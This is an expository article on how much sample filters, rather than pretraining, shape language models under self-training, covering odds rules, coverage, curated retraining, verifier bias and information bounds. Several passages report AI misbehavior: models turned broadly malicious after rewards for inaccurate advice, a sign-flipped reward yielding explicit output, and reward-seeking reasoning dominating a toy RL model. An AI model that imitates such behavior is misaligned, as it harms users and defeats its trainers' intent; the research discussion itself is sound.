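# How much a sample filter teaches in self-training tests of what a base model already contains

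## The self-training test and the ways outside information enters it

Self-training means training a language model on text that the same model wrote. Researchers mostly use it to make models better at mathematics or programming, but it can also test what a model already contains. The tester takes a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, has it write many answers, keeps some of them, and trains the model on those. If the trained model is a helpful assistant, that doesn't prove the base model already contained one, because the person or program that chose which answers to keep may have added information the model never had.

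### Samples, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers first train a language model to predict how a text continues, whether it is a news article, a computer program or a web forum conversation. This stage is called pretraining, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the term base model for a model that has gone through only this stage. A base model has no fixed manner and will continue a quarrel as readily as an encyclopedia article. It can even act as a rudimentary assistant if the text before the user's question looks like a record of an assistant being helpful. The paper mentions an early prompt that consisted of fourteen such conversations.

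To draw a sample, a program feeds the model a prompt, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer ends. Because the picks are random, two samples from the same prompt can differ a lot. A setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less frequent. A base model's coverage of a behavior is the probability it gives to answers that show that behavior. At 2% coverage, about twenty of every thousand samples will show it.

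Lambert's textbook on the later stages of training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how to fine-tune a model on kept samples. The model writes several answers to each chosen prompt, the answers are ranked, and the model is trained further on the top ones, while the rest are discarded. This training works much like pretraining on a tiny corpus, in that it makes each kept answer a little more probable, token by token.

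Reinforcement learning also uses the bad answers. In a common version, group relative policy optimization, the model writes several answers to one problem, and the training program compares each answer's score with the group's average. If two of eight answers are right and score 1, and the other six are wrong and score 0, the average is 0.25, so a right answer is 0.75 above it and a wrong one is 0.25 below. The program divides these gaps by the group's standard deviation, then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to the results. When all eight score the same, the gaps are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

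*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on kept samples, using the same base model (Qwen3-4B-Base), counting puzzles and answer checker for both. Reinforcement learning scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher on new puzzles. Fine-tuning barely changed the model's accuracy when it always chose the most likely next token, from 67.3% before training to between 65.9% and 69.6% after, depending on the training puzzles. Part of the gap seems to arise because the kept samples all came from the original base model, while reinforcement learning drew new samples from the changing model at each of 300 steps. Three rounds of fine-tuning, with new samples each time, closed 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap. The same filter can therefore change a model a little or a lot depending on the training method, so a self-training test that fails under fine-tuning might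 have succeeded under reinforcement learning.

### Five kinds of filter

A verifier checks whether an answer is correct. In Chaudhry's puzzles, it is a short program that compares the final integer in the answer with the known solution.

A reward model gives each answer a number. Developers usually build one by collecting comparisons between answers, from people or from another AI system, and training a model to predict them. In an example of Lambert's, a reward model scores four answers to one prompt 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the first goes into the training set. The selection rule also affects which answers are kept. Lambert's example has five prompts, and taking the five best answers overall, instead of the best answer to each prompt, selects two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. A reward model also has its own pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*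 (2026) compares reward models that started from two different base models, Llama and Gemma. The Llama ones leaned toward words of agency (roughly, getting ahead) and the Gemma ones toward words of communion (roughly, getting along), and further training on preferences did not eliminate the difference.

A judge is a language model that reads a question and an answer and returns a verdict. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) have a model judge its own solutions to mathematics, science and coding questions. The model first guesses the question from the solution and compares its guess with the real question. It then checks the solution's facts and logic, and finally its correctness. In the strictest setting, each check runs five times, and a solution must pass every time to be kept.

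Written principles, such as "prefer the answer that admits uncertainty", describe the behavior somebody wants, and a judge usually applies them. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), gives Anthropic's Constitutional AI as the standard case, where adherence to safety principles serves as the filter. *Open Character Training* (2025) shows how much the wording can affect a model's behavior by using hand-written constitutions to produce eleven different personas. However, its method starts from models that already follow instructions and does not rely on self-training alone.

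Seed demonstrations are example prompts and answers from outside the model, like the fourteen conversations above. They are a slightly awkward fit here because they act before there are any samples to filter, changing which samples the other filters can choose from.

### The inference and the objection

The self-training test rests on the following argument. The base model wrote every sentence in the training set. After training, the model behaves like an assistant, in that it answers the question, keeps a civil tone, and declines to help with a burglary. Since it was given no assistant's answers by another author to imitate, pretraining must have supplied the behavior.

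The objection is that the model wrote every kept sample, but something else decided which to keep. Suppose a base model answers rudely half the time and politely the other half, and a pool of 10,000 of its answers contains 5,000 of each. One researcher trains a copy of the model on the polite answers, and another trains a second copy on the rude ones. If the training works, the first copy will be polite and the second rude, yet both researchers can truthfully report that their model learned only from its own words. Both copies had the same pretraining, so pretraining cannot explain the difference between them.

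The mathematics of a single round makes the division of labor visible. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), fine-tuning on kept samples maximizes the sum, over all samples τ with a positive reward, of

μ(τ) · R(τ) · log π(τ)

where μ(τ) is the probability that the sampling model writes τ, R(τ) is the reward (1 for a kept sample, 0 for a discarded one) and π(τ) is the probability that the model in training gives to τ. This pulls the model toward a distribution proportional to μ(τ)R(τ). In self-training μ comes from the base model and R from the filter. With rude and polite answers at one half each, μ favors neither, and R does all the deciding. But the two factors multiply, so where μ is zero the product is zero as well. A filter cannot keep an answer that the model never writes, and to that extent the test does tell us something about pretraining.

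An experiment at OpenAI resembles the example of the two imaginary researchers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. One grader rewarded accurate answers in a narrow field such as health or car maintenance, and another rewarded inaccurate ones. The models trained with the second grader became malicious well outside that field, for instance when a user asked what they would do as ruler of the world, while those trained with the first did not. Because o3-mini is not a base model, the experiment shows what opposite filters can do but is not strictly a self-training test.

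Wang and colleagues nevertheless attribute the result partly to the starting model. A grader returns one number per answer, which conveys far less than a set of complete written answers, and here the number measured accuracy, not malice. They suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already had a representation of it. The starting model's safety training also mattered, since versions of o3-mini without it became substantially more misaligned. A defender of the self-training test can accept all this and argue that the grader selected the behavior but most of its content came from the model.

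*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug that reversed a filter by flipping the sign of the reward. The bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for drifting away from natural language, so the model produced fluent but "maximally bad output" instead of the gibberish one would have expected. Human raters had instructions to score sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent.

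### Entry points

The filter proper is only one of the places where outside information can enter. There are at least five:

- The keep-or-discard rule. Lee and Liang describe their aim as having a model improve "using only itself", but they wrote the judge's instructions, and the instructions matter. With a plain question about correctness, a Qwen3 model gained 4.9 points on average in two mathematics competitions. With the three-stage check it gained 8.4, from the same questions and the same number of solutions. When they left out the judging altogether, training made the model worse at coding than it had been.

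- The prompts and instructions for sampling. Lee and Liang took their questions, 53,125 of them in mathematics alone, from a public collection, and threw away the answers that came with it. A question without an answer still tells the model what to practice. Chaudhry found that the difficulty of the puzzles alone shifted the result of fine-tuning by 3.7 points. For manners the effect could be much larger: put "reply politely" in front of every prompt, and the half-rude model may have few rude answers left to filter.

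- Seed demonstrations. Fourteen helpful conversations in the prompt carry somebody's picture of a good assistant into the samples. A researcher can delete the conversations before training, and the samples will still bear their mark.

- The choice of run or checkpoint. Chaudhry tried nine settings for fine-tuning on each of three sets of puzzles, 27 runs in all, and kept for each set the setting with the best score on separate validation puzzles. Wang and colleagues reported the latest checkpoint at which incoherent answers stayed below set limits. These are sensible practices. They are also filters, which pick among whole models where the others pick among answers.

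- The evaluation. It need not touch the model's weights, but it settles what counts as the behavior. Wang and colleagues used 44 prompts and a GPT-4o grader with a rubric for malice, stricter than the one in earlier work. In one of Chaudhry's control runs, the reward went to any answer that stated a final result, right or wrong. Average accuracy over random samples rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, while accuracy with the likeliest token at each step fell from 67.3% to 63.7%. Whether that run "brought out" an ability depends on the number one looks at.

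### Three questions about credit

People who ask how much credit pretraining deserves may be asking any of three questions, and evidence that answers one does not settle the others.

Sampling can often show whether the base model could produce the behavior at all, without any training. With 64 attempts per problem, Chaudhry's base model solved 98 of 100 test puzzles. After reinforcement learning it solved about 96, no real difference at that sample size, but the accuracy of a single random sample rose from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%. Training had made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve occasionally. Coverage can also be set directly. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses preliminary fine-tuning to raise the probability of a target string or push it to nearly zero before reinforcement learning begins. But evidence that a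 model can produce a behavior is easy to get, since the half-rude model and most models trained on internet text can produce both kinds of answer.

The filter determined the direction in which the half-rude model changed. If the model had been polite 95% of the time, the filter's role would be less clear, since even training on randomly drawn samples would have left it polite. How much the filter determines the direction of change therefore depends on how the base model behaved at the start.

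Finding out what another filter would have produced requires a filter swap, which is a second run with the same base model and prompts but a different filter, or at least a good prediction of one. *PoEM* (2026) makes such predictions by using models already trained on other rewards to estimate what reinforcement learning on a new reward would yield. Where this works, the reason may be that the base model offers only a few directions that are easy to amplify, which would support crediting the result to pretraining. But different rewards may also share useful behaviors, which would not support that conclusion. The method is trustworthy only when the new reward pushes the model in a direction that the earlier rewards covered. Experiments that vary the base model and the filter together go further and measure how much each contributes.

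### What hangs on the answer

Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) argues that post-training works because it "selects over a normative prior" that pretraining has already created. The essay acknowledges that this claim can look unfalsifiable, since good behavior can be credited to pretraining and a base model's bad behavior dismissed as an outlier. It says two findings would count against the claim. One is that base models' tendency toward human behavior does not vary with the framing of the prompt, and the other is that post-training aligns an agent just as readily without any human-generated data. Neither test would detect the problem with the filter, because a base model could contain the whole range of human conduct and respond to framing as the essay predicts even if the selection of decent conduct came entirely from outside the model.

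An older relative of this view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes this measurable. It defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, and the information a model contains about the task as the drop in that length when the program can use the model's weights. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough to adapt a model to strong performance. Models fresh from pretraining typically needed megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores, and post-training cut this by orders of magnitude. This is good evidence that pretraining supplies most of the information. It is weaker evidence about what determines the direction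 of a model's behavior, because opposite instructions such as "be polite" and "be rude" are about equally short.

Where good conduct comes from affects where developers should intervene. If it comes mainly from pretraining, they should work on the corpus, as in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), where adding positive text about AI systems did more for alignment than removing negative text. If the filter selects among many possible characters, the people who write the principles, collect the comparisons or set the sign of the reward control the outcome. Both can be true. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that pretraining is never neutral and that fine-tuning then writes the preferences of institutions into the same parameters.

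## What repeated filtering does to a model's outputs in theory

One round of training on kept samples moves a model's output probabilities toward the base model's probabilities multiplied by the filter's rewards. Many self-training methods run several rounds and draw samples from the latest model each time, so the multiplication repeats. The filter's effect therefore compounds, and a behavior that the base model rarely shows can end up in nearly every answer.

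### The odds rule

Suppose a base model answers politely in 2% of its samples. A filter keeps a polite answer with probability a = 0.9 and a rude one with probability b = 0.05. Of 10,000 samples, 200 are polite and 9,800 are rude, and the filter keeps about 180 of the polite ones and 490 of the rude ones. The training set is therefore 27% polite. If training makes the model reproduce that mix exactly, the next pool of samples is 27% polite too. The same filter then raises the polite share to 87% in the second round and 99% in the third.

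The rule behind these numbers is simplest in odds, meaning the number of polite answers for each rude one. If a share p of the samples is polite, the filter keeps a·p polite answers for every b·(1 − p) rude ones, so

new odds = (a / b) × old odds

Here a/b is 18. The odds start at 2 to 98, or about 0.02, and rise to 0.37, 6.6 and 119 after one, two and three rounds. The change in each round depends only on this ratio, so a filter that kept 9% of polite answers and 0.5% of rude ones would change the model just as much, though it would need ten times as many samples to fill a training set of the same size.

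Swapping the two probabilities makes the filter more likely to keep rude answers than polite ones. About one answer in 880 is then polite after one round, one in 16,000 after two, and one in 286,000 after three. The base model, which is the same in both cases, sets the starting odds of a polite answer, and the filter determines whether those odds rise or fall.

Under this rule, even a very rare behavior can become common within a few rounds if the filter is strong. With a/b at 18, a behavior that starts at 2% passes 50% in the second round, and one that starts at one in a million passes it in the fifth. A weak filter slows the increase more than rarity does. With a = 0.55 and b = 0.45, going from 2% to 50% takes 20 rounds.

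In the one-in-a-million case, a pool of 10,000 samples has about a 1% chance of containing even one example. Otherwise, the training set has no examples, and multiplying a rate of zero by eighteen still gives zero. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so an exact zero usually comes from the size of the pool rather than from the base model. A researcher who draws a hundred times more samples may therefore "find" a behavior in a base model where a colleague with a smaller pool found nothing.

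Developers run into this in practice. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to teach Beam, a large language model for coding and reasoning, to decline questions whose answers it didn't know. The model rarely declined before reinforcement learning (RL), and "the behavior must be present before RL can reinforce it", so the team first fine-tuned it on examples, about two thirds of which were refusals to guess. They took these from an earlier version of Beam that had already gone through RL on such questions. Beam had written every example, but the rate at which the model declined no longer came from pretraining.

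### How much pretraining leaves within reach

If a filter can only amplify answers that appear in the samples, its results depend on how reliably pretraining makes good answers appear there. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study this in *The Coverage Principle* using the coverage profile, which compares the trained model with the distribution its pretraining text came from. An answer is badly covered at level N if its probability in the source distribution is at least N times its probability under the model. For example, an answer with a 10% chance in the source and a 0.1% chance under the model has a ratio of 100, so it is badly covered at N = 50 but not at N = 200. The coverage profile is the share of the source's answers that are badly covered at level N, so lower is better.

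Chen and colleagues prove that a low number is both necessary and sufficient for success when a program draws about N samples and keeps the best. They are more cautious about reinforcement learning, saying only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary".

The coverage principle is their finding that ordinary next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage as a by-product. Cross-entropy, the usual measure of pretraining, adds up the model's errors token by token, so the total for a whole answer generally grows with its length. Based on that total, one would expect the number of samples needed to grow exponentially with length. But in experiments on a graph reasoning task, coverage at the end of training did not depend on length, even though the accumulated error grew with it. Coverage could even get worse during one training run while the average error was still improving.

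This supports the self-training test, because it gives a reason to expect good answers in the samples even when the model predicts long texts poorly. But the theory assumes that the pretraining text contains good answers to the task at a reasonable rate. Also, the coverage profile is a share of all answers, so missing the rare ones barely changes it. In the paper's toy case, the text consists of 0s and, very occasionally, 1s. If the training set contains no 1s, the fitted model gives them probability zero, and no filter could ever recover a 1 from it. The coverage profile still looks excellent, because hardly any of the source's answers are 1s. The principle gives good grounds for thinking that a base model keeps what is common in its corpus, but much weaker grounds for thinking that it keeps anything rare.

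### Retraining on the favorites

Under the odds rule, there are only two kinds of answer, but real filters often grade answers. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) work out the effect of a graded filter in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their motivating example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users enlarge their favorite, the enlarged pictures end up in public datasets, and later generators train on them.

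In their model of selection, the generator draws K samples, and the user picks sample x with probability

e^r(x) / (sum of e^r over all K samples)

where r(x) is the reward, a number for how much the user likes x. The next generator trains only on the picks. If it can match any distribution, its new probabilities are

p_new(x) = p_old(x) · H(x)

where H(x) is K times the average chance that x wins against K − 1 random rivals. H can never exceed K. With four pictures to choose from, no output can become more than four times as probable in one round, however much people like it, so a behavior at 2% cannot pass 8% in the first round. As K grows, H(x) approaches e^r(x) divided by its average over all samples, and the odds rule returns, with the ratio a/b equal to e raised to the difference in reward.

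Ferbach and colleagues then prove that the expected reward climbs to its maximum. In each round the average of e^r rises by at least

((K − 1) / K) · variance of e^r / e^r*

where r* is the highest reward within the base model's reach. The variance does the work in this formula. As long as some samples score higher than others the average keeps rising, and it stops only when all samples score the same.

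They also identify the distribution the process ends at, provided the base model gives the top-scoring outputs some probability. It is the base model's own distribution, restricted to those outputs and rescaled to sum to one. The filter determines which outputs remain, and they keep the proportions the base model gave them. Suppose nine tenths of a base model's polite answers are formal and one tenth are chatty. If the filter scores all polite answers alike, the final model is always polite and is formal nine times out of ten, a proportion that comes from pretraining. If the filter scores chatty answers even slightly higher, the formal ones eventually vanish too, so a filter that grades more finely preserves less of the base model's variety.

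Repeated filtering can narrow a model's outputs, and a filter meant only to measure quality can also unintentionally favor some content. One experiment showed both effects in a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and cats. In each of ten rounds, the team generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that the image showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes, as expected. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it ranked first, so no class was deliberately favored. The classes still drifted apart in frequency, round after round, because the classifier was more confident about some than others.

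### A filter that is partly wrong

Ferbach and colleagues take the reward as given and ask whether the model maximizes it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, suppose instead that there is a truth to be learned and that the filter has it slightly wrong. Their setting is linear regression, the estimation of unknown coefficients θ* in

y = xᵀθ* + noise

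where x is a list of known inputs and y is the outcome. With a single input, θ* is just the slope of a line. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a first estimate to a limited number of real data points by least squares.
2. Generate synthetic outcomes by applying the estimate to chosen inputs and adding noise.
3. Pass each synthetic point to a verifier, which has coefficients θ_c of its own and accepts the point if |y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c.
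4. Fit a new estimate to the accepted points alone, and go back to step 2.

The verifier outputs only yes or no, not θ_c. Its bias is the distance between θ_c and the true θ*. A smaller radius r makes the verifier more selective, and σ_c allows for noise.

In an invented example with one input, the true slope is 2.0, the first estimate is 1.8 and the verifier's slope is 2.2. At x = 1, the model generates outcomes scattered around 1.8 with a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier accepts those between 1.2 and 3.2. That range excludes more low outcomes than high ones, so the accepted points average 2.08, which becomes the new slope. The next two rounds give 2.17 and 2.19. The error falls from 0.20 to 0.08, then rises to 0.17 and 0.19 as the estimate moves past the true slope towards the verifier's. A looser verifier, which accepts anything between 0.2 and 4.2, brings the slope to 2.02 after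 three rounds, but the slope still ends at 2.2. Without a verifier, the slope stays near 1.8 and drifts randomly because of sampling.

The early improvement can occur even when the first estimate and the verifier err on the same side of the truth. An estimate from few data points is noisy, so another handful of points might have given 2.3 instead of 1.8. The verifier pulls these possible estimates toward the same place, which reduces their scatter. Yi and colleagues split the expected squared error after one round into noise from the finite number of synthetic points, scatter inherited from the real data, and bias added by the verifier. The noise shrinks as the synthetic sample grows, and filtering multiplies the inherited scatter by a factor below one. Retraining helps when it removes more error from scatter than it adds through noise and bias. In simulations with eight coefficients, 100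 real points and 800 synthetic ones, retraining beat the original fit when the verifier's bias was small and did worse when it was large.

Over many rounds the bias wins. Yi and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between the estimate and θ_c, which they call the verifier's "knowledge center", is at most

ρ^(2k) × (its starting value) + a noise term

after k rounds, where ρ is a constant below one. The noise term vanishes if the number of accepted points keeps growing. The original estimate appears only in the first term, which shrinks fast: with ρ at one half, ten rounds reduce it to about a millionth of its starting size. Selectivity changes the speed of this convergence but has no effect on the endpoint. In a simulation of 60 rounds with a biased verifier, the estimates settled on the verifier's coefficients and away from the true ones, and a smaller r got them there sooner.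 Only an unbiased verifier leads to the truth, and even then it takes repeated rounds, because one round with unlimited synthetic data leaves some of the original error in place.

The same team tried the procedure on MNIST handwritten digits. They trained a small image generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. In each round a verifier, a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, kept the most realistic tenth of the images of each digit. With the best verifier, which had trained on all 60,000 real images, the generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained directly on the 60,000 images scored 17.56. Retraining without a verifier badly degraded the output.

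The generator had seen 500 real images and otherwise trained only on its own outputs, yet it performed nearly as well as one that had seen 120 times as many. Much of the improvement evidently came from what the verifier had learned, because the gains shrank when the team trained the verifier on fewer real images, and the weaker verifiers led to an early plateau or a decline. Under the self-training test's reasoning, the ability would have been in the 500-image model all along, which makes this result an uncomfortable analogy for the test. The generator also limited the gains, since Yi and colleagues attribute the eventual plateau partly to the limited variety it had learned from 500 images.

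The language experiment used SmolLM2-135M, a small pretrained model, first fine-tuned on an eighth of a collection of news articles with human-written summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarized the articles, and the filter kept the eighth of the summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. Scores rose over the early rounds and then leveled off, while with unfiltered retraining they stayed near the starting score. The filter could use the human summaries, so it was about as informed as a filter can be. But the model always chose its most likely next token and so wrote only one summary per article. The filter could therefore choose among articles, but not among different summaries of the same article.

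### Does the filter decide everything in the long run?

In the regression setting of Yi and colleagues' theorem, pretraining only provides a starting point, which enough rounds of filtering will erase. This is partly because the model is so simple. A line with a fixed amount of noise can represent only a slope, so once the slope has moved, no trace of the old estimate remains. The noise also gives every outcome some probability, so the verifier always has something to accept. Yi and colleagues caution that a domain like natural language may have no single "true model" to converge to. In Ferbach and colleagues' richer setting, the base model's proportions among the top-scoring outputs persist however many rounds of filtering are run. A language model has far more room than a line for habits that a filter doesn't score.

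Even for the behavior that the filter scores, training may stop before reaching the long-run result. If two base models are polite 2% and 20% of the time, one round of a filter with a/b = 18 raises them to 27% and 82%, and pretraining would seem to have made a large difference. After three rounds both are above 99%, and pretraining would seem to have hardly mattered. Only the number of rounds differs, and that depends on the researcher's budget. The odds rule probably also overstates the speed, since it assumes that training reproduces the kept mix perfectly. A real run can fall far short of that, as when Chaudhry's fine-tuning on correct puzzle solutions barely changed the model's accuracy.

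Many training methods also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. Reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly maximizes reward minus β times a measure of that distance, and its ideal solution is proportional to

p_start(x) · e^(r(x)/β)

Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds of retraining on curated samples, with K very large, lead to exactly this distribution with β = 1/t. A penalty of β = 1/3 therefore gives the same result as stopping after three rounds, however long the training lasts. With such a penalty, the starting odds always affect the result.

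Mixing in old samples has a similar effect. If half of every training set is unfiltered output newly sampled from the original base model and the other half has passed the politeness filter, the rate settles at about 48% instead of approaching 100%. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, mixing two parts real images with one part filtered ones kept the ten classes about equally frequent, while the average reward still rose before leveling off. It would be a little generous to credit all this to pretraining, though, because a developer chooses the penalty and the mixing ratio, and they keep the model near the base model whether or not the base model's behavior is good.

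Training also changes behavior on prompts where the filter never acted. The odds rule doesn't cover this, because it follows one behavior on one kind of prompt. Reflection AI trained Beam on tasks in which a simulated user left out necessary details, so the model had to ask follow-up questions. The filter for these tasks rewarded asking only where it was useful, but the model began asking needless questions in ordinary conversations, and the team had to add two graders that penalized this and similar habits. How far the habit would spread depended on the model, much as Wang and colleagues' reward for inaccurate advice in one field led to malicious responses in others. Behavior on unfiltered prompts therefore depends less on the filter, and more on what the model learned earlier, than the strong reading implies.

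*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory that divides the change in a population's average trait into two terms. These are selection, the tendency of a trait to spread when it is associated with success, and mutation, the average change between parent and offspring. The odds rule includes only the selection term. In the polite example, selection accounts for the whole rise from 2% to 27%, assuming the retrained model's answers perfectly resemble the kept ones. If training also shifts the answers in a way the filter did not select for, that shift counts as mutation. The paper concludes that fitness is sure to rise only when mutation rates are very low. By the same logic, a filter has a guaranteed effect only to the extent that training copies the answers it kept.

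### When rewards replace the keep-or-discard rule

Reinforcement learning follows a different rule from filtering and refitting, and the difference affects how much the base model matters. Reflection AI's report borrows an equation from population genetics for it. If π is the share of samples that show a behavior, and g is the behavior's advantage in reward over the alternatives, in standard deviations, then the log-odds L of the behavior change at the rate

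dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

where κη is a constant of the training setup. A positive g makes the behavior more common, a negative g makes it rarer, and a g near zero leaves it where it was. To that extent this is the odds rule again, with g in the role of the logarithm of a/b.

The new element is the factor π(1 − π). Under the odds rule, the log-odds rise by the same amount in every round. With this factor, they rise slowly while the behavior is rare, because each batch contains few samples of it to reinforce. With g held fixed, a behavior that starts at 0.2% takes about nine times as long to reach one half as a behavior that starts at 2%. Under the odds rule with a/b at 18, starting at the lower rate adds less than one round. A low starting rate, which filtering overcomes quickly, can therefore keep a behavior from emerging in a reinforcement learning run of ordinary length.

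The report's equations also imply that common behaviors become even more common relative to rare ones that earn the same reward. If two ways of being polite earn the same reward and one is ten times as frequent, each batch raises the frequent one's log-weight ten times as much. Filtering and refitting would leave their ratio unchanged. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* lists such "rich-get-richer dynamics" among the ways a model's starting point affects reinforcement learning. A mild habit from pretraining could become a fixed trait even if the reward never favored it over equally good alternatives.

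Reflection AI tested its approach on 318 training runs, fitting the constant κη on a single run and measuring the other quantities on the model before reinforcement learning. For the reward itself, the equation predicts a gain proportional to the spread of scores among answers to the same prompt. These predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler prediction based only on how often the model could succeed at least once in several attempts. Beam had already been fine-tuned on demonstrations, so the result applies to base models only by analogy. It still bears on how much of the gain to credit to the model and how much to the filter, because the better predictor, the spread of scores, depends on both. Answers that score very differently under one reward can all score alike under another.

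The advantage g need not stay constant either. In the toy model in the essay *Physics of RL*, each way of solving a task can improve with practice, and skills can carry over from one task to another. A pattern of reasoning that starts with no advantage can then become dominant if it improves quickly enough. In the essay's simulations, reasoning about how to obtain reward could start out rarer and still take over, provided the training tasks were more varied. If real training works the same way, the choice of prompts can affect which behavior becomes dominant even when the base model and the reward rule stay the same. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that practice at one way of solving a task never helps with the other.

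*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, moves this line of work from toy models to measurement. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several reinforcement learning setups and models.

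## How many bits a filter supplies

The odds rule describes how a filter changes a model's outputs, but not how much information the filter supplies. Defenders of the self-training test have a good argument that it supplies little. The yes/no labels from a whole training run can take up less space than a small photograph, while the base model takes up gigabytes. They conclude that nearly everything the trained model can do must come from pretraining. That conclusion is less certain, because a very short message can decide between very different outcomes.

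### Bits, entropy and divergence

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Two such answers can distinguish four possibilities, and ten can distinguish 1,024. When one answer is likelier than the other, the reply carries less information on average. Entropy measures that average. For a label that says "keep" with probability p, it is

H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

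This gives one bit at p = 0.5 and only 0.14 bits at p = 0.02, where almost every label is a predictable "discard".

A different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far training has moved a model's outputs. It is the average, over answers y that the new model writes, of

log( p_new(y) / p_old(y) )

With logarithms to base 2 the result is in bits. With natural logarithms it is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

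Suppose a base model is polite half the time, and training makes it always polite without changing anything else. Each polite answer is now twice as probable as before, so the divergence is one bit per answer. If the base model is polite 2% of the time, polite answers become fifty times as probable, and the divergence is 5.6 bits. If it is polite one time in a million, the divergence is 20 bits. The central claim of the argument from bits is therefore correct, since making a behavior universal takes fewer bits the more often the base model already shows it.

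### Ceilings

A yes/no label supplies at most one bit, so a filter that labels 10,000 samples supplies at most 10,000 bits. Picking one sample out of n supplies at most log₂ n bits, because there are only n possible choices. A pick from eight samples therefore supplies at most three bits, and a pick from 64 supplies at most six.

Picking the highest-scoring of n samples, known as best-of-n, also has a ceiling on how far it can move the outputs. The divergence from the base model is at most

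log n − (n − 1)/n nats

The formula comes from ranking the base model's possible answers by score. Let u be the share of its answers that score no higher than a given one. An ordinary sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between u = 0 and u = 1. The best of n samples is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as an ordinary sample to fall near u. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor, log n + (n − 1) log u, over best-of-n samples. Log u averages −1/n over those samples, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

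For n = 8 this gives 1.20 nats, or about 1.7 bits, and for n = 64 it gives 3.17 nats, or about 4.6 bits. Both are below log₂ n because the best of n samples does not always come from the top 1/n of the base model's answers. For n = 8, all eight samples miss the top eighth about a third of the time.

Many papers had treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Drawing more samples can at most double the probability of the better output, so the divergence never exceeds one bit, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when every answer is so improbable that the samples rarely repeat and no two scores tie. A filter that distinguishes only polite from rude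 answers produces ties constantly, so the half-rude model behaves like the two-output model. Best-of-64 moves it by less than one bit, while the formula gives 4.6 bits.

For reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) derives a ceiling on how much information an update can carry about the reward rule. Each update multiplies two terms. The first is the direction that would make the sampled answer more probable, which depends on the model and the answer but not on the reward rule. The second is the advantage, which is the answer's reward compared with its group's average. All information about the reward rule must therefore come through the advantage, a single number with few possible values. In one of the lab's runs, about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 samples each gave a ceiling of 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Ordinary fine-tuning on text supplies roughly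 one bit per token, so a single thousand-token answer can carry as much information as a thousand one-bit labels.

A filter can supply far fewer bits than the ceiling, and it supplies none if the starting model never earns a reward. But the ceilings also leave out the information in the prompts and any seed demonstrations, which enter as full text, so relying on the ceilings alone overstates what pretraining contributed.

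### A 26-byte update

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how little a model needs to store in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They argue that in reinforcement learning, only the reward carries useful signal, because most of the detail in the sampled text is irrelevant to the task. This signal is at most k·H(R) bits per prompt, where k is the number of samples and H(R) is the entropy of the reward. Over many samples, features that correlate with reward add up and the rest cancel out. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written solutions, has no reward to separate useful detail from noise, so the model has to absorb every token. They therefore expected reinforcement learning to work with much smaller updates.

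Their method, TinyLoRA, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to them. Each weight matrix W becomes

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions of W, and the P matrices are random and stay fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, and many weight matrices can share them, so the team could train a model of more than seven billion parameters by adjusting 13 numbers. At 16 bits each, these numbers take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes, the same as 26 characters of plain English text.

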